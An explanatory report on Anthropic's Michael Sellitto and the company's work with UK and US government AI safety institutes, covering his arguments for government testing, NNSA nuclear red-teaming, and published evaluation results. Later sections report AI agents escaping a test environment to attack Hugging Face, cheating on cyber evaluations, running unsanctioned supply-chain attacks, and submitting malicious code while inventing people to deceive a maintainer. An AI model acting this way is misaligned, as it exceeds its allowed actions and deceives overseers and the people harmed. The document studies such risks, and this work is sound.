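# Michael Sellitto on Anthropic's Work with Government AI Safety Institutes

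## Who Sellitto is, what the institutes are, and what he has said

Michael Sellitto is a policy executive at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, and has been one of the people who deal with governments on its behalf. He has argued publicly that governments should be able to test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and that developers should give governments the access to do so. Anthropic has given such access mainly to the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both opened in 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute. Neither can require a company to hand over a model, so what they test depends largely on what developers agree to.

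### Career and title

Sellitto came to AI from cybersecurity policy and diplomacy. He is an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to its biography of him, *Michael Sellitto*, he was director for cybersecurity policy on the National Security Council staff at the White House from 2015 to 2018. He led international engagement on cybersecurity there and promoted a framework for strategic stability in cyberspace. Before that, he was special assistant to two deputy secretaries of state, and his work covered worldwide cyber policy and counterterrorism strategy. His White House years spanned the Obama and first Trump administrations, which is useful context for his one long interview, given in November 2024, just after Trump's second election victory.

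He then became the founding deputy director and first staff member of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which works on AI research, education and policy. CNAS credits him with establishing HAI's reputation among policymakers.

The biographies list no technical work on AI models. The jobs they do list would make a person comfortable with letting outsiders attack a system, which is routine in cybersecurity, and with working with agencies that keep their findings secret. Many software companies dislike both practices. This is an inference from his jobs, and he has not made the connection himself in any known remark.

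He also sits on the board of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to support safety research and share safety practices among developers of frontier models. He is therefore an interested party when he talks about government testing, both as an executive of a company whose models the institutes test and as a director of the developers' association.

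Sellitto's title has changed several times, and his present one is slightly uncertain. In August 2023, Politico called him head of geopolitics and security policy. SCAI's *Michael Sellitto* (2023), a biography for the Singapore Conference on AI that December, called him "Head of Geopolitics and Security" and described his job as examining how AI affects national competitiveness, international relations and international security. By November 2024 he was head of global affairs, and MLex's *Anthropic, South Korea explore cooperation on AI safety, cyber risks* (2026) still called him that in May 2026.

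On 4 August 2026, Anthropic named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, as its first chief global affairs officer. Cuéllar reports to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, Reuters). Anthropic's announcement puts him in charge of policy, strategic international engagement and government relationships worldwide, which appears to cover most of what a head of global affairs would do. The announcement does not mention Sellitto. Milken Institute's *Michael Sellitto*, an undated biography of the kind that speakers supply themselves, calls him Head of International Policy, while CNAS uses his older title, head of global affairs. "Head of International Policy" is probably current, since it fits better with Cuéllar's appointment, but neither biography has a date that would confirm this. Sellitto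 was head of global affairs when he gave his 2024 interview.

### The two institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies how to test them. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) says such institutes aim to build governments' technical capacity to check the risks of frontier models. A government without that capacity has to rely on what developers report about their own products. The UK and US set up institutes early, and others followed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes started in 2024 with ten founding members, including Japan, Kenya and the EU. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up their own institutes.

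Rishi Sunak's government launched the British AI Safety Institute in 2023, amid the alarm about catastrophic risk that led to that year's summit at Bletchley Park (Coulter, 2025, *UK drops 'safety' in AI Security Institute rebrand*). The Labour government that followed renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Accounts differ on how much changed beyond the name. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute had dropped its partial focus on societal risks such as misinformation and bias, and had gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. But the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said in a statement carried by Computer Weekly that the focus had been on security from the start. Both accounts can be true if the societal work was always the smaller part. Along with the new name, the government announced that it would work with Anthropic on using AI in public services,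 which made the company a partner of the government whose institute was testing its models.

By May 2026 the institute had roughly 100 employees, drawn from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that they had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, including Claude. The institute started out inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. However, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in September 2026 the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government, responded to the Financial Times about the institute's dealings with Anthropic, so the institute may have changed departments.

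Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) traces the American institute to an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, dropping "safety" from the name as the British government had done with its own institute four months earlier. Chris Fall, the center's director in May 2026, still described its work in NIST's terms, as "measurement science".

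The institutes get access to a model, test it, and pass on what they find, and the developer decides what to do next. Neither government set its institute up as a licensing regulator, which could keep a product off the market by refusing permission, as a medicines agency can. Britain's AI Security Institute calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations" in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. After Anthropic released its Claude Mythos 5.1 model without UK pre-release testing, Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that relies on labs to volunteer their models "has no teeth", in a post quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Governments do have other ways to restrict a model. In 2026, Dastin reports, the Trump administration used an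 export control directive, an instrument of trade law, to temporarily stop Anthropic from selling two of its top models to foreigners.

Access to a model matters most before release, when a developer who learns of a weakness can still add safeguards or hold the model back before users have it. Pre-deployment testing means testing by outsiders at this stage. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* uses the term for a test that the two institutes ran jointly in 2024.

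Red-teaming, one way to do such testing, means deliberately trying to make a system do harm or fail in order to find its weaknesses. A fixed set of questions can give comparable scores across models, whereas a red-teamer improvises and follows up on apparent weaknesses. The practice is well established in cybersecurity, where companies employ hackers to break into their own systems. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* shows that it carries over awkwardly to chatbots, whose failures are harder to recognise than a break-in. In one contest, a participant got a model to rate doctors as more valuable than people in other professions, and the experts on hand could not agree whether the model had failed.

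The institutes usually get access to models under a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement that states what two parties intend to do, usually without legally binding them. According to NIST's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed one with the US institute in August 2024, covering access to major new models before and after public release.

### What he has said

Sellitto's known public record on these matters consists of five published items. Only one is a full interview, and three come from a single week in August 2023.

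That week, some 2,200 people at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, took turns attacking chatbots from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies. Participants picked a challenge, such as extracting stored credit card numbers or drawing out political misinformation, and scored points when they succeeded. The organisers hid which company's model was which. CyberScoop reported that White House involvement was needed to bring the companies in. Sellitto spoke to reporters as Anthropic's representative.

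In order of date, the items are these:

- 13 August 2023, a news agency report. Fortune (2023) ran an Associated Press story with a phrase of his from a press briefing, on how little anyone yet understood about the models.
- 14 August 2023, a news report. Chatterjee (2023), in *Hackers in Vegas take on AI*, quotes one sentence from him in Politico, on governments at hacker conventions.
- 18 August 2023, a news feature. CyberScoop spoke to him on the sidelines of the event about why a company needs outside red-teamers.
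- November 2024, an interview in question-and-answer form. This is FedScoop's *Anthropic eyes FedRAMP accreditation in quest to sell more AI to government*, which the outlet edited for clarity and length. It covers selling AI to federal agencies, a classified nuclear-safety test, voluntary safety commitments, the incoming Trump administration, exceptions to Anthropic's usage rules, bias, and the prospects for common US and European rules.
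- Late 2024, a news report. FedScoop's article on the first joint test by the two institutes carries a short remark from him.

Of the three DEF CON quotations, which total about eighty words, only the one in Politico mentions governments. In it, Sellitto observed that DEF CON and Black Hat, another security convention, had gone from fringe gatherings that law enforcement frowned on to "something that governments participate in a really significant way". He was describing who attends the conventions. He may well have welcomed the change, given his old job, but he did not say there that governments should test AI models or that companies should give them early access.

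His comment to CyberScoop comes closer to an argument. "One thing you just can't do internally is red team at scale," he said, adding that Anthropic had a large evaluation team but still needed a broad group of people with different backgrounds to try things from different angles. This is a case for outsiders in general, and it fits a hall full of hackers, students and amateurs better than a government laboratory with a hundred specialists, who have knowledge a crowd lacks but not its numbers or variety. The remark from the press briefing, that understanding the models' capabilities and safety problems "is sort of an open area of scientific inquiry", is an admission that Anthropic did not have the answers either, but it does not address who should look for them.

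The FedScoop interview is far longer, but it also needs careful reading. Its headline subject is FedRAMP, the security approval cloud vendors need before they can work with federal agencies, so Sellitto was speaking partly as someone with a product to sell to the government. The testing he discusses at length is done by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the nuclear stockpile. He never names the AI Safety Institute in his printed answers, and the reporter wrote the sentence about Anthropic's research agreement with it. The interview is therefore good evidence of what he thought about government testing, but indirect evidence of what he thought about the institutes. His remark in the report on the joint test bears on them most directly.

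Sellitto has also made appearances that left no published text, which show what his job involved but add nothing to what is known of his arguments. Paris Peace Forum's *Michael Sellitto* lists him as a speaker at a round table on voluntary corporate commitments on AI on 11 November 2024. In May 2026, he was among the Anthropic executives who met South Korea's science ministry and officials from the country's AI Safety Institute. DigitalToday had reported that the talks in Seoul would focus on Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities. MLex lists cooperation between Anthropic and the Korean institute on model safety as one of the subjects of the meeting.

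CNAS lists a Washington Post brief, "Pacing AI without Washington", as "By Michael Sellitto". This doesn't show that he wrote it, because CNAS gives the same label to the Politico and CyberScoop stories, which only quote him. There is no sign that he has given parliamentary evidence.

Others at Anthropic have also spoken about the institutes. When the company signed its agreement with the US institute in August 2024, the emailed statement came from Jack Clark, a co-founder and then its head of policy, not from Sellitto. Alder reported that Clark said the collaboration drew on the institute's "wide expertise" to test models rigorously before widespread deployment.

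## Why Sellitto says governments should test AI models

Sellitto's main reason for wanting governments to test AI models is that governments know things about national security that AI companies do not. He put it most compactly in his late 2024 remark on the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and he described one case, a nuclear test, at length in his FedScoop interview. He never set the argument out in steps. A reconstruction of it runs roughly like this:

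1. Anthropic worries that people will misuse AI models to cause a catastrophe, in ways that affect national security.
2. Much of the knowledge of what would affect national security sits inside government.
3. A single institute can bring that knowledge together from across government.
4. So AI companies should support the institute and let it test their models.

The concern about misuse is clearest for nuclear information, which Sellitto told FedScoop is "obviously very sensitive" because of the consequences if it got into the wrong hands.

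The claim about knowledge matters because a tester has to know the right answer. If a model describes a bomb component, someone who has read only the open literature may be unable to tell whether the description is real help, a harmless textbook fact or a plausible mistake. A company can hire physicists, but it cannot give them classified weapons secrets. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, Marina Favaro, then Anthropic's national security policy lead, made a slightly narrower claim than Sellitto's, crediting federal agencies with "unique expertise" for judging some of the national security risks that AI systems pose. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, agreed in the same article that her agency's expertise suited it to this work. Both had an institutional reason to think so, but the claim is hard to dispute for nuclear weapons. It is less obvious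 for hacking, where private companies have a good deal of the expertise.

When Sellitto gave the interview, the idea of a single institute gathering this knowledge was still mostly a plan. On 20 November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), with itself as chair. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members came from four departments:

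- Defense, including the National Security Agency
- Energy, with ten of its national laboratories
- Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency
- Health and Human Services, through the National Institutes of Health

Each member would lend its specialists and equipment. Together, the members would develop new ways to evaluate models, assess national security risks and run red-teaming exercises, in fields from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities.

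The case for a hub is largely practical. Without one, a developer would have to arrange access separately with the nuclear specialists, the code-breakers and the biologists, and each group would have to learn how to test a language model. The taskforce also continued after the administration that created it left office, and NIST says the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. That is evidence that agencies wanted to join, but not that pooling their knowledge improved any particular test.

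### The nuclear test

Sellitto's own example is a testing effort that began in April 2024, before the taskforce existed. NNSA staff started red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to find out whether someone could use it to help develop a nuclear weapon. They then tested its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. Anthropic told Axios it believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment.

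A chatbot user's questions normally travel to servers run by the developer or a cloud company. NNSA's testers could not use Claude that way, because questions based on weapons secrets might themselves reveal secrets. So Anthropic worked with Amazon Web Services, which already sold classified computing to the government, to put Claude into a top-secret cloud. Sellitto called this "a pretty significant engineering effort" and said it was meant to give officials confidence that whatever went into or came out of the model would stay protected.

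Sellitto said that by November 2024 the test had built up the Energy Department's ability to do such work. Developing good evaluations is currently "somewhat of an art", he told FedScoop, and staff at the national laboratories had picked it up quickly. This fills a gap in the expertise argument, since knowing weapons physics does not make someone good at testing a chatbot. A physicist who asks one blunt question and gets a refusal has learned very little, whereas a practised red-teamer will rephrase the request or break it into pieces that look innocent. The test therefore needed both the laboratories' knowledge of physics and Anthropic's knowledge of the model.

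He also claimed that the laboratories had "become a resource to others" who wanted to do something similar. He did not name the others or describe the help they got. Ten national laboratories joined the taskforce that same month, which is at least consistent with his claim.

Sellitto was more guarded about the findings. Anthropic was "expecting some information to be shared" about the nature of the risks, "if any", and would use it to strengthen Claude's guardrails and the classifiers that watch for misuse. It also hoped to work with the Energy Department to share any lessons about safeguards with other developers. So seven months into the test, Anthropic was still waiting for at least part of the results. The public has never seen them, so outsiders can't say how dangerous NNSA found Claude to be, if at all.

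### A classifier, then a stop-work order

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that on 21 August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier it had built with NNSA and the national laboratories. A classifier is an AI system that sorts content into categories, as a spam filter does with email. This one separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

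According to Anthropic, after a year of red-teaming, NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level low enough to share with the company. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier. They could not test it on real conversations without exposing users' data to the agency, so they used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

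On the artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. Those figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, so the false-alarm result comes from a fairly small number of harmless prompts. If the set had 300 prompts, for example, about 80 would have been harmless, and a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 3% or 4% could still raise no false alarms on 80 prompts. Harmful prompts are much rarer in real traffic, and Anthropic itself says nuclear conversations are rare. Among all the students, engineers and newspaper readers who ask Claude about nuclear matters, a 3% or 4% rate could therefore produce many more false alarms than correct detections.

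The classifier produced some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of live traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic judged that the classifier performed well, but gave no error rate for real use.

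This is close to what Sellitto had said Anthropic would do with the Energy Department's information. Anthropic also promised to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, where he is a board member, so that other developers could build the same safeguard with NNSA.

Six months later the partnership ran into a dispute over how the Pentagon could use Claude. Sellitto had told FedScoop in 2024 that Anthropic had relaxed its usage rules for some national security agencies, mainly for analysing intelligence, but kept its restrictions on targeting people for harm and on domestic surveillance. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic conceded most points but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

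NNSA complied within days. It told its teams to "pause work" it funded that used Anthropic's AI, and sent the company stop-work orders, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). An NNSA spokesperson told Salem, for *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026), that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. As worded, the pause would also cover red-teaming, since testing Claude requires using it.

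Anthropic sued. The court suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled mostly for the company on 27 August, finding that officials had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism. But the March injunction still let agencies take any lawful step they could have taken before the president's order, which would include declining to work with Anthropic. There is no public confirmation that NNSA has resumed testing Claude.

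The episode shows a risk of relying on the government's expertise, which Sellitto did not discuss. If only the government has the knowledge a test requires, a company that falls out with the government can lose the test. The nuclear work stopped even though nobody in this dispute had complained that Claude leaked nuclear secrets. The classifier was less vulnerable to the dispute because Anthropic already had the list of warning signs and ran the system itself.

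### Objections and replies

The need for secret knowledge supports government testing, but not necessarily before release. In Sellitto's own example, NNSA specialists were testing a model that the public already had. Anthropic unveiled Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and the testing was due to continue until the following February. Testing that takes a year is hard to fit into the weeks before a launch.

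The argument supports testing before release only with a further premise, that some harms cannot be undone. A developer can patch a model after release, but it cannot take back instructions that a user has already saved. CEPA reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the UK institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that all were fixed before the launch. This seems a good case for testing before release when a short test can reveal the flaws. For slower work like NNSA's, it supports starting before release and continuing afterwards, which the US agreements of August 2024 allow.

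It does not support a compulsory approval process, and Sellitto had reasons to be wary of one. In the same interview, he complained that things Anthropic submitted for government certification sometimes went into "an unknown black box for some period of time", with nobody clearly responsible for moving them along.

Another weakness is that the argument is about people misusing a model, but some of the most worrying incidents of 2026 involved models misbehaving without anyone asking them to. CEPA describes one in which OpenAI's cybersecurity models escaped a closed test environment, connected to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a digital library popular with developers. Classified information about bomb design doesn't help predict such incidents. The relevant knowledge is how a model was trained and how it behaves in unusual situations, and the developer has most of it. *Alignment*,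 Anthropic's page on the team that studies such risks, lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude during the company's own evaluations and internal use.

The best reply is that the two dangers draw on the same abilities. A model that can break into a power company's network for a criminal could also do it unprompted, so government specialists who measure how well it hacks learn something about both. They would not learn how likely the model is to act on its own. Outside testing of that likelihood needs a different justification, such as a company's temptation to go easy on its own product. Sellitto's 2023 remark to CyberScoop about outside red-teamers came closer to such a justification, though it did not mention conflicts of interest.

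Some private organisations also have the skills to test AI models. METR, a research institute in Berkeley, specialises in testing whether models can replicate autonomously, and Apollo Research in London looks for deception and scheming. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the UK institute, told CEPA that he doubted any single outside evaluator could set global standards. The need for secrecy doesn't by itself mean that governments must do the testing, because they can give private citizens security clearances. Anthropic's own staff hold clearances, and in principle an independent evaluator's staff could too.

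Sellitto argued for supporting a government institute, which companies can do while also using METR and Apollo. Clearances take time (the Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic for its top-secret facility clearance), and they would not give a small non-profit a weapons laboratory's depth of expertise. So his argument holds up well for nuclear weapons and probably for other fields where the crucial facts are classified. Elsewhere, a government institute is one competent tester among several, and the case for using it would depend on its quality or independence.

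Anthropic also had a financial interest in government testing. In the interview where he described the nuclear test, Sellitto said that Anthropic wanted to provide services to agencies directly and not always through a partner. Putting Claude into a classified cloud for NNSA gave the company experience it could use with paying customers, and it had launched a partnership to supply US intelligence agencies only a week before it disclosed the nuclear test. FedScoop reported that Anthropic later made Claude available to the entire staff of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Six days after the classifier announcement, Anthropic (2025) introduced an advisory council of former senators and security officials to help it find government uses for its models and deepen its public partnerships.

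Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit, later cited the top-secret evaluation as a reason to doubt that the company was ever a security risk. Anthropic says the dispute put hundreds of millions of dollars at stake in the near term.

A commercial motive does not make Sellitto's argument wrong, and anyone can see without relying on his word that weapons secrets are classified and that the taskforce exists. Anthropic also risked government business over a principle in 2026, although that principle concerned how customers use Claude, not who tests it. The motive matters more for his reports of success, because outsiders could not see the results. When he said the nuclear test had produced "a number of really good outcomes", he was speaking for a company that wanted to sell to the same government.

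## What the access agreements provide and what the first tests found

Unlike NNSA, the AI safety institutes have published some of their findings from testing Claude. Their work with Anthropic became public in June 2024, when Anthropic launched the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and disclosed that UK AISI had tested it beforehand. UK AISI had shared its results with US AISI under a partnership the two institutes announced that April. *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* (Hersey, 2024) reported that UK AISI was thought to have received only one other model since it opened, from Google DeepMind, despite developers' promises.

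How much testers can learn before a release depends on how long they have access to the model, whether they can test it without its safeguards, and what the developer tells them about how those safeguards work. Anthropic's launch post included none of these details and reported no results.

### The US memorandum of August 2024

The American institute got its June results second-hand, but its memorandum with Anthropic, announced on 29 August, allowed it to test models itself. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* outlines the terms. They include access to major new models before and after release, and joint research on evaluating capabilities and risks and on reducing those risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to Anthropic, in close collaboration with its British counterpart.

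NIST published a press release but not the memorandum. The release does not define a "major" model or specify how long before launch the institute gets one. It also does not specify whether the testers can have a version without safeguards, or whether they can publish a finding that the company wants to keep private.

The announced terms do not let US AISI delay or block a release, nor do they oblige Anthropic to take its advice. If the testers found something alarming, they could tell the company and the rest of the government, but Anthropic would still decide whether to release the model. A developer under a voluntary arrangement can also choose not to submit a model, as Anthropic did in Britain with Mythos 5.1.

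MeriTalk reported in May 2026 that CAISI had since renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, and had signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under the new agreements, developers may provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. CAISI did not disclose whether Anthropic's revised agreement includes the same provision.

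### The first joint test

In autumn 2024 the two institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. They gave Anthropic their findings before the release and published them four weeks after it, on 19 November.

In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) cover four domains: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests. They compared the new model with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, all of which were already on the market. The comparison helps to show how much danger a release would add, because a new model makes less difference if criminals can already use one that hacks equally well.

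In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent, acting in a series of steps. The testers gave it a task and some software tools, and it proposed a command. The test system ran the command in an isolated environment and returned the output, and the model then proposed another, until it succeeded or ran out of steps. In the hacking tasks, it had to find a hidden string of characters called a flag. A task counted as solved if the model found the flag at least once in ten attempts. Allowing several attempts makes sense because a real attacker can often keep trying until something works.

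| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, "technical non-expert" level (29 tasks) | UK AISI | 90% | 82% |
| Hacking, "cybersecurity apprentice" level (14 tasks) | UK AISI | 36% | 29% |
| Hacking, public competition challenges (40 tasks) | US AISI | 32.5% | 35% |
| Improving machine-learning models (average score) | US AISI | 57% | 48% |
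| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% | 35% |

UK AISI's non-expert tasks should be within reach of someone like a software engineer who knows little about security. An apprentice has one to three years of professional experience in the field. The new model solved non-expert tasks fairly reliably and about a third of the apprentice tasks. Its percentage lead at apprentice level represents a difference of one task, five against four. On the American challenges, it solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14. These results give little sign that the new model was more dangerous as a hacking tool than its predecessor.

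US AISI tested the model's biology skills with multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without extra software, the model did significantly worse than human experts on every kind of question except reading tables from research papers. The institute then gave it a programming environment with standard biology packages for two kinds of question. The tools raised its performance on DNA and protein sequences from well below the experts to slightly above them, but made no clear difference on molecular cloning. Testing only without the tools would have underestimated what a user with ordinary software could get from the model. The questions did not cover biological weapons. UK AISI also tested biology but did not publish its findings.

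Both institutes also found that users could routinely get around the version of the safeguards they tested, as earlier research had found with other AI systems.

The institutes said they had limited time to try out their tests, fix problems, run the full set and write up the results. They warned that users with more time would probably find better ways to use the model and to get past its safeguards. They had also spent far less on some tasks than a human expert would have cost, so the scores may understate what a determined user could achieve. They said nobody should read the results as an indication of whether the model was safe to release.

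Much of the American half of the testing used public tests that any competent laboratory could have run, and it drew little on the government knowledge central to Sellitto's argument. The day after the results came out, US AISI announced the taskforce meant to bring that knowledge together. UK AISI added more that outsiders could not easily reproduce, using hacking tasks it had written privately.

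### Deeper access in 2025

By the following year the institutes were getting much more than a short look at a finished model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), an unsigned company post, describes work that began as consultations and grew into continuing tests at various stages of development. Anthropic says it gave the testers:

- prototypes of new safeguards before they went into use
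- versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected
- internal documents on how the safeguards worked, their known weaknesses and the detailed content rules
- direct access to the scores that its misuse classifiers produced

Testers need the unprotected versions to find out what a model can do, because a refusal to help with an attack doesn't show whether the model is capable of helping. They also need a protected version to test how hard it is to make the safeguards fail.

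Anthropic concluded that deeper access let the testers find subtler weaknesses, and that a long relationship worked better than a single evaluation because the testers came to know the system. The two sides were in daily contact at critical times. Anthropic still saw a place for public bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, alongside the specialists' work.

Anthropic says one discovery by the testers led it to "fundamentally restructure" its safeguards instead of patching a single flaw. The company has an interest in looking cooperative, and outsiders cannot check how large the change was. But the company is also admitting that government staff found a serious weakness in its safeguards, which makes its account more believable. This is the clearest public example of the institutes' work changing something Anthropic built.

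Access this deep also shows the testers how to defeat Claude's safeguards. A company would be reluctant to give such access to people it did not trust or whose security it doubted.

### What the institutes published in 2026

The British results show how quickly models' hacking ability grew. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports that Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a cyber range, a simulated network where a model has to carry out a whole attack. UK AISI estimated that this 32-step attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

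Anthropic later gave the institute a newer version, which showed an improvement that a single test before launch would have missed. It finished the same range in six of ten attempts, and a second range that no model had completed in three of ten, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

UK AISI then built a harder range, called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. It published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 1 December. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The institute had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a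 head start. The result is therefore strong evidence of the model's ability, but much weaker evidence of what a criminal could do with the public version against a well-defended company.

Cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is if testers miss it. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a July 2026 study in which the institute found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

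The institute has also started testing whether models attack without being told to, a risk that Sellitto's argument about misuse doesn't cover. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI gave it simulated hacking exercises to see whether it would go beyond its instructions. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that the model carried out attacks of this kind, which target software that other people's systems rely on. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it did so more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

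Simulation had become more attractive because a test with live internet access had gone badly wrong. UK AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* describes the worst case, in which an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Giving a government institute access to a model can therefore create risks if the institute cannot contain it.

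CAISI's published evaluations from 2026 show less about what it does with privileged access. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, about eight months behind the American frontier (Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). In July it judged GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, similar in overall capability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Both are open-weight models that anyone can download, so CAISI needed no agreement with their developers to test them. By November it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

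### Do the results change what developers do?

Anthropic's account and the fixes OpenAI made before launching GPT-5 are reasonable evidence that the institutes' findings change safeguards. The evidence that the findings change release decisions is much weaker.

In April 2026, UK AISI found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview at finding security vulnerabilities. Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 was nevertheless generally available, while Mythos Preview was not. OpenAI may have had more confidence in its safeguards than Anthropic, or it may have accepted more risk. UK AISI describes its testing as pre-deployment, so Anthropic may have seen UK AISI's results before it restricted Mythos Preview, but there is no public evidence that they affected the decision.

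OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra after the simulated attacks. That doesn't prove OpenAI ignored the findings, because UK AISI had switched off the classifiers designed to block such behaviour.

Some effects of the testing would be hard to see from outside. A company that delays a launch by a week to fix a flaw has little reason to announce it, and neither does an institute that relies on the company's goodwill. Developers may also fix problems early because they know testers are coming. To judge how much the testing matters, outsiders would need to know what each developer changed after a test and whether that delayed the launch. Anthropic's 2025 post covers some of the changes but gives no dates and does not mention a delayed launch.

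## Whether voluntary access survives a change of government

When Sellitto spoke to FedScoop in November 2024, President-elect Trump had promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and no statute protected the US institute. FedScoop asked Sellitto how much of Biden's AI policy would last, and his answers can now be checked against two years of events.

### What Sellitto expected

He declined to speculate about specific decisions but expected broad continuity. "I don't think we should expect dramatic departures," he told FedScoop, referring to keeping the US competitive. The reporter summarized his view more broadly, as a belief that AI policy would not change radically. He came closer to that view later in the interview, saying that some changes would certainly come but that he saw reason to think key components of existing policy would stay.

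His reason was that helping companies to test and secure their systems was "apparently a bipartisan idea". As examples, he said Biden's order had directed NIST to offer developers guidance on red-teaming and a National Security Agency center to offer guidance on cybersecurity. For a developer, giving a government laboratory an unreleased model is a much bigger step than receiving optional guidance, and Sellitto did not say whether he thought both parties supported that too.

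He also expected the new administration to keep adopting AI. He wanted the federal government to settle on "some baseline set of requirements" for the technology, because that would give American diplomats and the Commerce Department a basis for negotiating with other countries.

Sellitto thought the companies' promises would hold even if American policy changed. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from around the world, including Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to have something like a responsible scaling policy, which is a set of published rules that require stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. Sellitto said companies therefore already had a commitment that was "kind of international", whatever happened in the US.

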